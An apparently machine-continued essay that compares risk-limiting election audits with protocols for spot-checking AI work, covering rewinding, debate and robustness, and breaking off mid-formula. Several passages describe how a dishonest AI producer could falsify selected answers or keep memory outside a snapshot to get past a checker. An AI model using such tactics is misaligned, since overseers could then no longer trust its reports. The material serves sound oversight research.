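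Batch comparison also uses the machine's records, but only the subtotals for each batch. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* notes that auditors cannot assume errors are spread evenly, because a faulty or malicious count at one location could put many in the same batch. If batches are equally sized, at least a share m/2 of them must contain errors to change the winner, even if every error is as damaging as possible. Auditors therefore need about as many batches as a ballot comparison audit needs ballots, and they must read every ballot in each batch. In Fuller and colleagues' example for Connecticut, with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, batch comparison would take over 500,000 ballot readings, against around 1,200 for ballot comparison. The 1,200 is about twice the error-free 622, so it presumably allows for some errors.

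Reviewers of AI work should ask the producer for a result on every unit instead of just a total, because they can then confirm a claim with a smaller sample. The AI system that compared 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers preferred the first chatbot in 5,600 of them. If it reports only that total, a reviewer needs to judge about 423 pairs on average to confirm the lead at a 5% risk limit. If it lists its verdict on each pair, 51 are enough, provided the sampled verdicts are all correct. Had the result been 5,060 to 4,940, a reviewer with only the total would have to judge most of the pairs, while one with the full list would need 518.

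The reviewer can use the list without trusting it, provided that the individual verdicts add up to the reported total and the producer hands over the list before learning which pairs the reviewer will check. False verdicts then make the audit longer, but they cannot raise the chance of accepting a wrong conclusion above the risk limit.

### Making do with subtotals

When auditors cannot match records to ballots, they can use ONEAudit, Stark's method for running a ballot comparison audit with subtotals. Suppose a precinct reports 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, a lead of 800 votes among 1,000 ballots. The auditors give each ballot an artificial record that credits Alice with a lead of 0.8 votes. If they draw a ballot for Alice, its record understates her lead by 0.2 votes, and if they draw one for Bob, its record overstates her lead by 1.8 votes.

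Nearly all these records are wrong, but that does not matter, because the total overstatement is just the reported lead minus the true lead. Any two sets of records with the same reported lead therefore have the same total overstatement. If that total is smaller than the reported lead, Alice won.

How much work the artificial records save depends on how alike the ballots in each precinct are. Stark works through an election with 20,000 ballots, a 5% margin and real records for half the ballots. The other half come from ten precincts, five favoring each candidate. The expected sample sizes at a 5% risk limit are:

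| Method | Precincts split 900 to 100 | Precincts split 990 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch comparison | 7,250 | 5,300 |
| Polling | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| ONEAudit | 800 | 170 |
| Ballot comparison with every record | 125 | 125 |

Stark also estimated how many ballots auditors would have to examine in two real elections. For the 2020 presidential election in California, with a 28.7% margin, ONEAudit would need around 70 ballots and batch comparison 26,700. The audit that state law required covered about 178,000. For Georgia's 2022 contest for secretary of state, with a 9.2% margin, ONEAudit would need 1,380 ballots and batch comparison 103,300. Georgia examined more than 231,000.

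These savings come mostly from reading single ballots instead of whole batches. Plain polling, which ignores the subtotals, would need 72 ballots in California, almost the same as ONEAudit, and 700 in Georgia, about half as many as ONEAudit. Stark expects that with a better-tuned test, ONEAudit would need no more ballots than polling. Likewise, an AI producer's subtotals for each part of a job can't replace a list of individual results unless the units within each part are very similar.

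Sometimes every ballot has a record, but finding the ballot for a particular record takes too long. Fuller and colleagues propose drawing a ballot first, reading the identifier printed on it and then looking up its record. In Connecticut, at a 1% margin, this requires 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods. If several ballots carry the same identifier, other records could belong to no ballot, and auditors who start from the paper would never check them. The method therefore includes a test for duplicates. A log of AI work could have the same fault if some entries matched no work the system had done.

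### Counting mismatches without weighing them

Auditors using the Kaplan-Markov method need to know how much each error affects the margin. This is hard to work out for some voting rules, and may often be hard for AI work. In *Doing More With Less* (2026), Ek, Blom and colleagues study a simpler method they presented in 2025. Auditors record only whether each sampled ballot matches its machine record. They accept the outcome once they have strong evidence that the total number of mismatches is smaller than the number needed to change the winner.

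This audit requires only a lower limit on the number of ballot records that would have to be wrong to change the winners. Researchers can compute that limit for many transferable-vote contests that no other efficient audit can handle. In the Glasgow ward of Greater Pollok, which elected four councilors in 2022, at least 161 of the 8,869 records would have to be wrong. In simulations, auditors needed to check an average of 168 ballots if every record was accurate and 349 if 0.3% were wrong.

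The method is wasteful when errors are common, because it treats every mismatch as if it counted against the reported winner. Ek and colleagues simulated contests with 100,000 ballots in which at least 1% of the records had to be wrong to change the outcome. The average sample was 312 ballots with no mismatches, 1,143 with a mismatch rate of 0.3%, and 95,137, close to a full count, with a rate of 1%.

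In the chatbot comparison, at least 600 of the 10,000 verdicts (6%) would have to be reversed to change the winner. With that much room for error, the audit takes an average of 50 checks in the simulations if every verdict is right and 106 if 1% are wrong. The reviewer only has to agree or disagree with each verdict, but people often disagree about which of two answers is better. If the reviewer rejected 10% of the verdicts, equally often in each direction, the mismatch audit would end in a full check even though the first chatbot would keep its lead. An audit that took account of the direction of each error, and kept its bets small, could stop earlier.

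## The trusted record, the random draw and the full count

The tests described so far protect against a wrong winner only if the paper record shows how people voted, auditors can draw any part of it, nobody can predict the draw, and a full count determines the winner when the sample is inconclusive. No formula can make up for failing one of these conditions. They depend on procedure and law, and states meet them to different degrees.

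### A record that software cannot quietly change

Ronald Rivest and John Wack coined the term "software independence" for the first condition, that no software fault can change the winner undetectably. Appel and Stark (2020) explain in *Evidence-Based Elections* why nobody should count on faultless software. Good commercial programs contain about one bug per 1,000 lines, and the best about one per 10,000. At those rates, an operating system of 50 million lines, such as Windows 7, has between 5,000 and 50,000 bugs, and an attacker may be able to use some of them to replace the vote-counting program.

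Paperless touchscreen machines fail the test because the only record of a vote is what the software stored. A ballot marked by hand passes because a faulty scanner can misread the mark but cannot change it. Hand-marked ballots can also be read very accurately. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, only 0.01% of the 2.4 million votes were too ambiguous for the state board to interpret, and the scanners' totals agreed with the hand recount to 99.99%.

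The paper ballots must then reach the auditors intact. Appel and Stark call the checks on this a "compliance audit". The checks cover administrative procedures, physical security and the chain of custody, which is the record of who held the ballots and when. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, Georgia requires officials to maintain the chain of custody throughout an audit and to log the seal numbers on ballot containers before and after the hand count. An audit can do harm if custody fails. If the machines count correctly and somebody then swaps ballots in storage, the audit will probably go to a full count, which will replace the right winner with the wrong one.

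The main dispute is over computer-printed ballots. Voters make their choices on the touchscreen of a ballot-marking device, which prints them on paper for a scanner to count. The devices help people who cannot mark paper by hand, and Georgia uses them for all voters at its polling places. But if the software prints the wrong name on enough ballots and voters miss it, the paper record is wrong, and even a full hand count will confirm the wrong winner.

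Appel and Stark cite two measurements of how often voters would notice. In a 2018 election in Tennessee, DeMillo and colleagues found that 47% of voters did not inspect their printouts. The others looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballots had 18 contests. Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election with real voters in which the device changed one vote on every printout, and only 7% of the voters noticed.

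Appel and Stark dispute the claim, sometimes made by defenders of the devices, that a few careful voters are enough because they act as a kind of random audit. In their example, hacked devices alter 5% of the votes in a contest and 7% of voters catch the change. One voter in 285 then complains and gets a new ballot, while 4.65% of the votes stay altered. If each of those votes went to the rival candidate, the margin would move by 9.3 percentage points. The voters who complained could not prove that the machine was at fault, and few officials would cancel an election on their word.

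Appel and Stark consider software independence too weak, because a fault that a single voter can detect satisfies the definition even if nobody can act on it. They want a system to be "contestable", meaning that a software fault which changes the outcome always produces public evidence of a problem. They also want it to be "defensible", meaning that officials can prove that a correct outcome is correct even if the software misbehaved. In their view, hand-marked ballots with careful custody meet both standards and machine-marked ballots meet neither.

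Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, argues that hand marking is the greater danger. After the June 2026 runoffs, the state checked all 1,111,856 ballot images in a separate audit that confirmed the outcomes of 91 contests. The state reported that every ballot error came from hand-marked ballots (Georgia Secretary of State, *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots*, 2026). This is evidence that machines read printed ballots more reliably than handwritten marks. It does not answer Appel and Stark, because an audit that starts from the printed text cannot detect that a device printed the wrong name.

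Georgia's hand audits partly check the devices. In the 2024 election, the scanners counted QR codes, which voters cannot read, while the auditors counted the text printed on the same ballots, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC. The audit could therefore catch a device that put different votes in the code and the text, but not one that put the same wrong vote in both. *The Decisive Power of Indecision* (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024) defines risk-limiting audits only for elections in which voters have verified the record. Whether Georgia's audits meet that definition depends on whether barely glancing at a printout counts as verifying it. None of these figures shows that a device has altered votes in a real election.

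In AI work, the counterpart to paper ballots is a trusted record that the AI system did not write and cannot alter, such as a study's original measurements. If the system produced both the evidence and the conclusion, checking a sample can show only whether the two agree.

### A complete list of the ballots

Auditors can draw only the ballots that their manifest lists. Suppose the machines report 5,100 votes for Alice and 4,900 for Bob, but one batch holds another 250 ballots, all for Bob, that the machines didn't count and the manifest doesn't list. Bob won by 50 votes, but every ballot the auditors can draw matches its record, so a comparison audit is certain to confirm Alice's win. The manifest was off by 2.5%, slightly more than the 2% margin.

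A manifest with the right total can also mislead auditors if its batch sizes are wrong. For example, a tied election might have two batches of 5,000 ballots, one with 80% for Alice and the other with 20%. If the manifest lists the first batch as 5,500 ballots and the second as 4,500, auditors who draw in proportion to those sizes will sample the first batch too often. On average, 53% of their sample will be for Alice, and a polling audit may well confirm that she won. Fuller and colleagues note that errors in batch sizes can void the guarantee once they are proportionally about as large as the margin.

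When auditors cannot find a ballot they have drawn from the list, they assume it was a vote for the loser. If the machine had recorded it as a vote for Alice, it counts as a two-vote overstatement, which more than doubles the sample at a 10% margin. Auditors also treat a paper ballot with no machine record as if the machine had credited it to Alice. Specialists call ballots that exist only on a list "phantoms" and describe this rule as turning phantoms into zombies, because the missing ballots come back to count against the reported winner.

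Auditors can work with an incomplete list if they know how many ballots it could be missing and assume the worst about them. If they had known that the first election might contain up to 10,250 ballots, they would have assumed that the extra 250 were for Bob. That would have erased Alice's lead of 200 and led to a full count. The Marin auditors did something similar when they left two batches unread and subtracted 195 votes from the margin.

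The list cannot come from the voting machines, because a fault in the machines could then hide ballots from the audit. People have to count the paper instead. Where voters feed their own ballots into scanners, workers empty the ballot bags, stack the paper and count it sheet by sheet, at an estimated 1,158 ballots an hour. In Fuller and colleagues' model, making this list, called the manifest, takes up 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. California would need nearly 14,000 hours for it and Connecticut about 1,450. The estimates depend on assumptions, such as 90% of the ballots staying neatly stacked in their bags, but the assumed counting speed is within the range of 895 to 1,469 ballots an hour that Connecticut recorded in a pilot.

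Fuller and colleagues propose checking the machines' batch sizes by sampling instead. Staff first weigh or measure the stacks to estimate each batch's size to within about 5%, which rules out gross errors. They then draw some batches at random, favoring larger ones, and count the ballots in each by hand. If a sampled batch differs too much from the size the machine reported, the test fails. If all the sampled batches pass, large errors in the reported sizes are unlikely, and the auditors set aside part of the risk limit and part of the margin to cover the remaining possibility of error.

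For California at a 3% margin, the method requires staff to count about 21,000 ballots for the manifest instead of 16 million. The sample for a ballot comparison audit rises from 263 ballots to 836 because the auditors have less margin and less risk to work with, but the whole audit takes 32 hours, 438 times less than before. For Connecticut at a 1% margin, staff count about 73,000 of 1.7 million ballots, the sample grows from 1,020 to 3,496, and the audit takes about 121 hours.

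Even with a complete list, duplicate identifiers can hide fraud when auditors start from the paper. If ten ballots for Bob share one identifier, the one record with that identifier can correctly show a vote for Bob while nine other records, which match no ballot, show false votes for Alice. To test for duplicates, auditors check the sample for blank or repeated identifiers.

A group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. The search for duplicates works for the same reason, and the sample it needs grows only with the square root of the number of ballots. In Georgia at a 2% margin, with an exact manifest, the search still needs about 50,000 ballots, ten times as many as the comparison of votes.

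For AI work, the counterpart of the manifest is a complete list of the claims or steps the conclusion depends on. A producer that compiles its own list can leave out the step that fails, so the checker needs an independent way to confirm that nothing is missing. The checker should also count any listed item that nobody can find as an error.

### Fixing the report before rolling the dice

Officials must commit to the reported results before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will read. Otherwise someone could falsify only the records outside the sample, or falsify any records and correct the sampled ones after the draw.

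Colorado follows this order. After the 2026 primary, its counties finished counting on July 10 and the state drew the random number on July 13, according to Yellow Scene (2026). The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) also require counties that practice the audit before the election to upload their manifest and ballot records with a hash of each file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one vote in the file would almost certainly produce a different hash, so anyone who has the original hash can detect the change.

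The draw takes place in public. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a meeting at which 20 rolls of ten-sided dice gave a 20-digit number called the seed. There are 100 quintillion possible seeds, too many for anyone to prepare for them all. Staff enter the seed into a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns it into a list of ballots to pull. The same seed always produces the same list. For its March 2024 presidential primary, the state rolled 49879697059735635258. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2024 Presidential Primary Election* (2024) gives this seed and links to the program's source code, so outsiders can repeat the selection.

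Homan reported in May 2026 that 20 participants in Georgia each roll one die, so no single person chooses the number. According to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026), the people who rolled for the November audit were state employees the office had picked at random.

The counterpart for AI work is a frozen output. The producer hands over its conclusion, list of claims and intermediate results, or hashes of them, before the checker draws the sample. If the producer also answers questions during the check, it must not be able to change its answers based on earlier questions.

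### Batches in Georgia, single ballots in Colorado

Georgia finished its audit of the midterm elections on November 18, 2026. The audit covered 20 contests, six statewide and 14 for Congress, with a risk limit of 5%. That was a record number of contests for the state, although a 2020 audit had read far more ballots. Auditors counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). They checked some ballots for more than one contest, so they made 1,539,171 checks in total. The reported 99.98% match implies roughly 300 discrepancies, which officials attributed to the normal error of a hand count.

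The total is so large because Georgia samples whole batches of ballots. Its polling-place scanners leave the ballots in random order, so auditors have to count every ballot in each batch they draw. Batches in this audit averaged 1,750 ballots. The number of contests also adds to the work, since ballots from one congressional district provide no evidence about who won another.

Georgia's 2024 presidential audit required far more counting because it sampled whole batches instead of individual ballots. At the 2.2% margin, a ballot comparison audit with a 5% risk limit and no errors would need about 280 ballots. Georgia counted 753,651, which would take more than 5,200 hours at the 25 seconds per ballot that Fuller and colleagues assume. According to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), the state drew 442 batches, and 381 of them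 matched the machine totals exactly.

Colorado can compare single ballots because most of its votes arrive by mail. Almost 95% of its voters used mail ballots in November 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*). Staff scan mail ballots themselves, so they can keep them in a known order. They also handle every ballot when opening the envelopes, which makes the manifest easier to compile. This helps Colorado set a stricter limit. Its limit for the 2025 audit was 3% (Colorado Secretary of State, 2025, *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election*), whereas Rhode Island has used 9% and Virginia 10%.

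Colorado's November 2026 audit found no discrepancies caused by voting-system errors, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). The state says the same of every audit since 2017. Other discrepancies can still arise, for example when a voter's mark is ambiguous or staff pull the wrong ballot, and the audit of the 2020 presidential election produced hundreds of them.

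### Texas and its critics

Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in the same month, after five years of pilots. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to select the sample, and the audit included the Senate race, which James Talarico won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, quotes two critics. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" because it checks only a fraction of the votes. She wanted officials to do a full paper count and investigate voters' eligibility. Joe Oltmann, a conservative podcaster who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count and every custody record.

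The complaint about sample size is weak. At a 12-point margin, a polling audit that drew single ballots from across the state would need to read only about 420 on average to meet a 5% risk limit, and rolling dice to select them keeps anyone from choosing which ones are read. But a risk-limiting audit does not check whether voters were eligible, so Logan's demand for an investigation is a separate matter. Oltmann is right that custody records matter, because the audit's guarantee depends on the paper ballots. A full hand count would depend on them too, and it would not settle the dispute over printed ballots. According to Verified Voting, most Texas counties use ballot-marking devices for all voters.

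A losing candidate could object instead that a 5% risk limit leaves one chance in 20 of missing a wrong result. In a 2024 paper, Fuller and colleagues respond to this objection by proposing a competitive audit, in which each candidate's representatives inspect the ballots under supervision and submit their own record of how every ballot reads. If two records support different winners, they must differ on at least one ballot, and reading that ballot counts against one of them. The number of ballots the auditors read does not depend on the margin, although each side must first prepare a complete record. Similarly, two AI systems that reach opposite conclusions could help show a checker where to look.

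### A count that can overrule the report

The last condition is that a full count must be possible and its result must prevail. Colorado's election law, in FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits*, adopts this standard by defining an incorrect outcome as one that differs from what a full recount would show.

Georgia chose to count all of its roughly five million ballots by hand in November 2020 because the machine count put Joe Biden only 0.3% ahead of Donald Trump. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), it was the largest hand count of ballots in US history. Workers in all 159 counties went through 41,881 batches in about a week. At 25 seconds a ballot, the count would have taken nearly 35,000 hours of work.

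The hand count gave Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, which confirmed the winner. VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) puts the difference between the hand and machine counts at 0.1053% of the total vote. The margin differed by only 0.0099% of the total vote, or about 500 votes, compared with Biden's lead of 12,284. Hand and machine counts ordinarily differ by 1.0% to 1.5%, according to research that VotingWorks cites, so a difference this small is good evidence that both counts were done carefully.

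However, the hand count did not replace the machine totals as the official result. Verified Voting points out that Georgia's statute doesn't specify whether an audit is binding. This made no difference in 2020 because both counts had the same winner, but it is unclear which would have prevailed if they had disagreed. Without a rule that the hand count prevails, an audit can expose a wrong outcome but cannot guarantee that anyone will correct it.

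Other states leave officials some choice about how to escalate. In Colorado, discrepancies that could affect the outcome lead to a second round, and the state can hold as many rounds as it needs or order a full recount, according to Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026). Texas law allows a full hand recount if necessary. Auditors can safely add rounds if they continue the same test. But two separate tests, each with a 5% risk limit, could together let through nearly 10% of wrong outcomes, so auditors who start again need a smaller limit for later rounds.

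For AI work, the counterpart to the full count is a fallback that can settle whether a conclusion is correct, such as an expert review of every claim or a complete repetition of the analysis by other means. Where nobody can carry one out, users can still refuse to rely on any conclusion that the sample fails to confirm. The risk limit still holds, because it applies only to wrong conclusions that the audit accepts. However, a sound piece of AI work would go unused if an unlucky sample failed to confirm it.

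## Spot-checking long AI computations whose answer tolerates some errors

The closest formal counterpart to an election audit for AI work comes from cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. Only human judgment can settle whether each passage is sound, and having a person read every passage would cost too much. They model such a task as a long computation that repeatedly needs answers from an oracle, an outside source such as a human expert or a database like the web. Anyone can question the oracle, but nobody can see how it arrives at its answers. The producer runs the whole computation and reports an output, and the checker wants to confirm that output by asking the oracle far fewer questions than the producer asked.

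Most parts of an election audit have a match here. The oracle is the trusted record, and each question with its answer is a sampling unit. The checker's description of the computation serves as the manifest because it fixes the number of questions. However, a computation may lack a margin, so Chen and colleagues limit their main protocols to robust computations.

### What robustness means

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are false. Suppose a computation asks 10,000 yes-or-no questions, whose true answers are 6,000 yes and 4,000 no, and outputs the majority answer. Up to 999 answers could be false without changing the output, so ε is just under 10%. A computation that outputs "yes" only when all 10,000 answers are yes has no useful robustness, because one false answer can change its output.

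The definition needs more care when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a false answer can lead to questions that would not otherwise have come up. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as false only if the oracle would answer that same question differently. A false answer therefore counts as one error even if it changes every later question. To be robust, the computation must still reach the right output, which is demanding for work that builds on its own early findings.

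### Why a few hundred checks are enough

Suppose the producer reports a wrong output, along with a list of answers that leads to it. If at most a fraction ε of those answers were false, the output would be right, by the definition of robustness. More than a fraction ε must therefore be false. A checker who picks an answer at random and asks the oracle the same question has more than an ε chance of exposing a false one. The chance that t random checks all miss is at most:

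(1 − ε)^t ≤ e^(−εt)

If ε is 1%, 299 checks bring this chance below 5%. It takes 29 checks if ε is 10%, and 2,995 if ε is 0.1%. The length of the computation doesn't matter, so 299 checks work as well for a billion questions as for 30,000. A ballot comparison audit uses nearly the same arithmetic. With a 2% margin, at least 1% of the ballots must be misread to change the winner, and an audit that finds no errors needs to check 310 ballots.

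Unlike an election audit, these protocols reject the output if a single checked answer disagrees with the oracle. That does no harm in the model, where the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but human experts are less consistent. If an expert contradicted one in 1,000 of an honest producer's answers, a checker who made 299 checks would reject sound work 26% of the time. Stark criticized early election audits for having no way to deal with small errors like these. The checker could instead make 628 checks and tolerate up to two mismatches. The chance of accepting a wrong output would still be below 5%, and sound work would pass 97% of the time.

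### Holding the producer to its answers

As in an election audit, the producer must commit to its list of answers before the checker draws the sample. The output must also follow from the list, because a producer could give 10,000 correct answers and still report the wrong conclusion. In an election, anyone can check this by adding up the ballot records, but a checker may not be able to rerun a computation that took an AI system days.

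Chen and colleagues handle both problems with cryptography. In their most efficient protocol, the producer first runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. It hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it sends to the checker. Changing any record would change this final hash, so the producer is committed to the whole list.

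Next, the producer gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a list matching the final hash and that the computation, when it uses the answers on that list, asks exactly the listed questions and reaches the reported output. The checker then picks 2/ε positions at random, which is 200 if ε is 1%. The producer reveals the records at those positions, along with the hashes that connect each one to the final hash, and the checker asks the oracle each question. In a list of a million records, each revealed record needs only about 20 connecting hashes.

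The theorem guarantees only that a wrong output passes at most half the time, which is far looser than an election's risk limit. Five separate runs would lower this to about 3%. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the producer lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Guan and colleagues doubt that relying on such unproven assumptions is prudent when AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny. Chen and colleagues also have a version without cryptography, but its checker has to do more work as the computation gets longer.

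### Resetting the model between questions

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with saving and restoring the AI model's state, which a checker could not do with a person. After the model finishes the computation, the checker saves a snapshot and restores it before each new question. The model has no memory of earlier questions, so its answers cannot depend on them and are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance.

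The same method lets the checker confirm that the output follows from the answers. The model encodes its record of the computation in a form that the checker can test by reading a few symbols, and the checker resets the model before reading each one. The guarantee holds even if the model has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store information outside the snapshot, because that information would survive the reset. The checker therefore needs control of the machine, and a customer who uses a model through a vendor's website would have to trust the vendor to make sure nothing survives.

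Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that takes only six inked pixels of an image as input and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Each computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel samples from one image and accepted a proposed digit if the classifier output that digit for more than half of them. The number of samples ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million).

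The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, so nearly a third of the oracle's answers had to be false to change the output. The checker needed a median of about 76 oracle queries to keep the chance of accepting a wrong output below one in a trillion, and the number of queries hardly grew with the size of the computation. Nine queries would be enough if a 5% chance of accepting a wrong output were allowed. For the largest computations, the checker took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, but the producer took about 60 times as long.

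These results show that the protocol works in practice, but they give little evidence about how many real tasks are robust, because the researchers used only images for which the 256-view computation accepted the right digit and had a robustness of at least 1/8. The computations were also simple majority votes, and Guan and colleagues point out that a checker could have estimated the majority from about as many random views without the producer's help, much as in a polling audit. The protocol is needed only when a computation does more than count the answers, or uses them to choose later questions.

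### When the output depends on every answer

Some computations cannot be checked this way. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol lets a checker verify every computation that consults an oracle unless the checker makes nearly as many queries as the computation does, or at least not far fewer. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle's answers are random and nobody can work out one from the others. The result holds even if the checker can question the producer over many rounds, and even if a cheating producer has limited computing power.

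The proof uses a computation whose output changes when a single answer changes, such as one that asks 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. Flipping a randomly chosen answer changes the correct output, but a dishonest producer can send the same messages an honest producer would have sent before the flip. A checker who makes 100 queries has a 1% chance of asking about the flipped answer. If the checker misses it, everything looks the same as in the honest case, which the checker has to accept, so the checker also accepts the false output.

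The theorem does not rule out efficient checks when the oracle has more structure. Chen and colleagues show that one query is enough if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal a false one. A database can be converted into this form, but no one knows how to convert a lawyer's judgment.

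*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes that the oracle digitally sign each answer. The producer can then prove that it used genuine answers, and the computation does not have to be robust. However, the checker must trust whoever holds the signing key. If the oracle is a human expert, the expert must also answer every question and sign each answer, so the method saves the checker's time but not the expert's.

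### Debate between two models

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is another way to check computations that have no margin. Two AI models defend opposite outputs and narrow their disagreement to one small question, which a human judge then settles. Debate needs no margin because the honest model can point to the false answer. The competitive election audit that Fuller and colleagues propose works similarly.

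Chen and colleagues object that debate depends on assumptions that may be unrealistic. One model must be truthful, both must have the same abilities, and training must give them the right incentives to argue. If two similar models make the same mistake, neither will challenge it.

Even a truthful model can lose a debate if it can't find the error in its opponent's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a dishonest model that claims a very large number is prime. The model divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both models that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But finding out which may take more computing than either model can manage.

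Their solution changes the opponent's task from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches a question that a person can judge. The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

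Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimate will be off by only one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that neither model can find.

This makes an honest prover's task harder, because the estimator can slightly lower the probabilities of many claims at once. If a conclusion needs 100 separate claims to be true, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. Their main theorem requires that if the probability of each smaller claim shifts by less than a set amount, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less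 than half that amount. The 100-claim argument is far from stable, but if the conclusion needed only a majority of the claims to be true, its probability would hardly change.

Stability is similar to robustness, but its absence has different consequences. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to win with a correct conclusion, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one. If a computation is less robust than the checker believes, a false output can pass the spot-check. The guarantee for debate is also weaker than a risk limit in that it concerns average rewards over many questions during training and does not limit the chance of error for any single conclusion.

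### Where the margin comes from

Election auditors can calculate a margin from the reported votes, but the robustness of a computation depends on the true answers, which the checker hasn't seen. If the checker overestimates the robustness, the guarantee fails.

Suppose the true answers to 10,000 questions are 5,010 yes and 4,990 no, but the checker believes the computation is 6% robust. With a 5% risk limit, the checker therefore makes 49 checks. A dishonest producer changes 11 answers from yes to no and reports a majority for no, by 5,001 to 4,999. The 49 checks will miss all 11 false answers about 95% of the time. An election auditor would see that the reported lead was only two votes and check nearly everything.

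When a conclusion depends on a total, the checker can avoid this problem by taking the margin from the reported answers, as in the comparison of two chatbots. This works no matter how close the true result is.

Other computations are harder, because the checker would have to show that no set of answers close to the reported one leads to a different output. With 10,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^10,000 possible sets. If later questions depend on earlier answers, one changed answer can affect the rest of the computation, as in an instant-runoff count. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust. They also assume the checker has a full description of the computation. Election law sets out how to count votes, but often nobody has written down how the answers in a research project determine its conclusion.

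### Repeating the questions

If a task is not robust, its designers may be able to make it robust. Chen and colleagues suggest asking each question in different words, or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. They argue that people make mistakes anyway, so an output that a few wrong answers could change would not mean much.

Majority answers work well against scattered mistakes. If five people each get 10% of the questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on only 0.9% of them. But they offer much less protection against a producer who can choose which answers to falsify. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each passage of a 1,000-passage contract, which is acceptable only if every passage is sound. To get one bad passage accepted, the producer has to falsify 51 of the 101,000 judgments, or about 0.05%. The checker would need about 5,800 checks to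 have a 95% chance of finding one of them. With one lawyer per passage, 950 checks would be enough. Adding more lawyers would not help, because the producer would still need to falsify only about one judgment in 2,000.

Repetition creates a large margin when all the answers bear on the same conclusion. In the MNIST experiment, every view was a vote on the same digit, so a dishonest producer would have had to falsify nearly a third of the views to change the result. A checklist in which every item must pass has no such margin unless it can be rewritten so that one false item causes errors throughout. The PCP theorem makes this possible for formal proofs.

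Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use majority votes, in their case to make arguments stable. They show that this works if every question has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence. But their protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, the majority may support a false conclusion.

Suppose the five people still get 10% of the questions wrong, but half of those errors come from a misunderstanding they all share. The majority will then be wrong on slightly more than 5% of the questions, and adding more people with the same misunderstanding cannot bring that below 5%. Spot-checks won't reveal the shared errors if the expert who serves as the oracle has the same misunderstanding. Election auditors face the same difficulty when a ballot-marking device prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice.

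Shared errors can also make a weak conclusion look secure. If 101 lawyers misread a clause in the same way, their unanimous verdict appears to have a very large margin, although it rests on one mistake. The same can happen when an AI system answers several versions of a question. The checker should count repeated answers toward the margin only if there is separate evidence that their errors are independent, for example that the answers came from people with different training who used different sources.

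## Proofs, where one false step can be fatal

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if every step is valid, so it has no margin for error. If one step in the 1,000-step argument discussed earlier is false, a checker who reads 100 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

More generally, suppose m of the N steps are false and the checker reads k different steps. The chance of finding at least one false step is:

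P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

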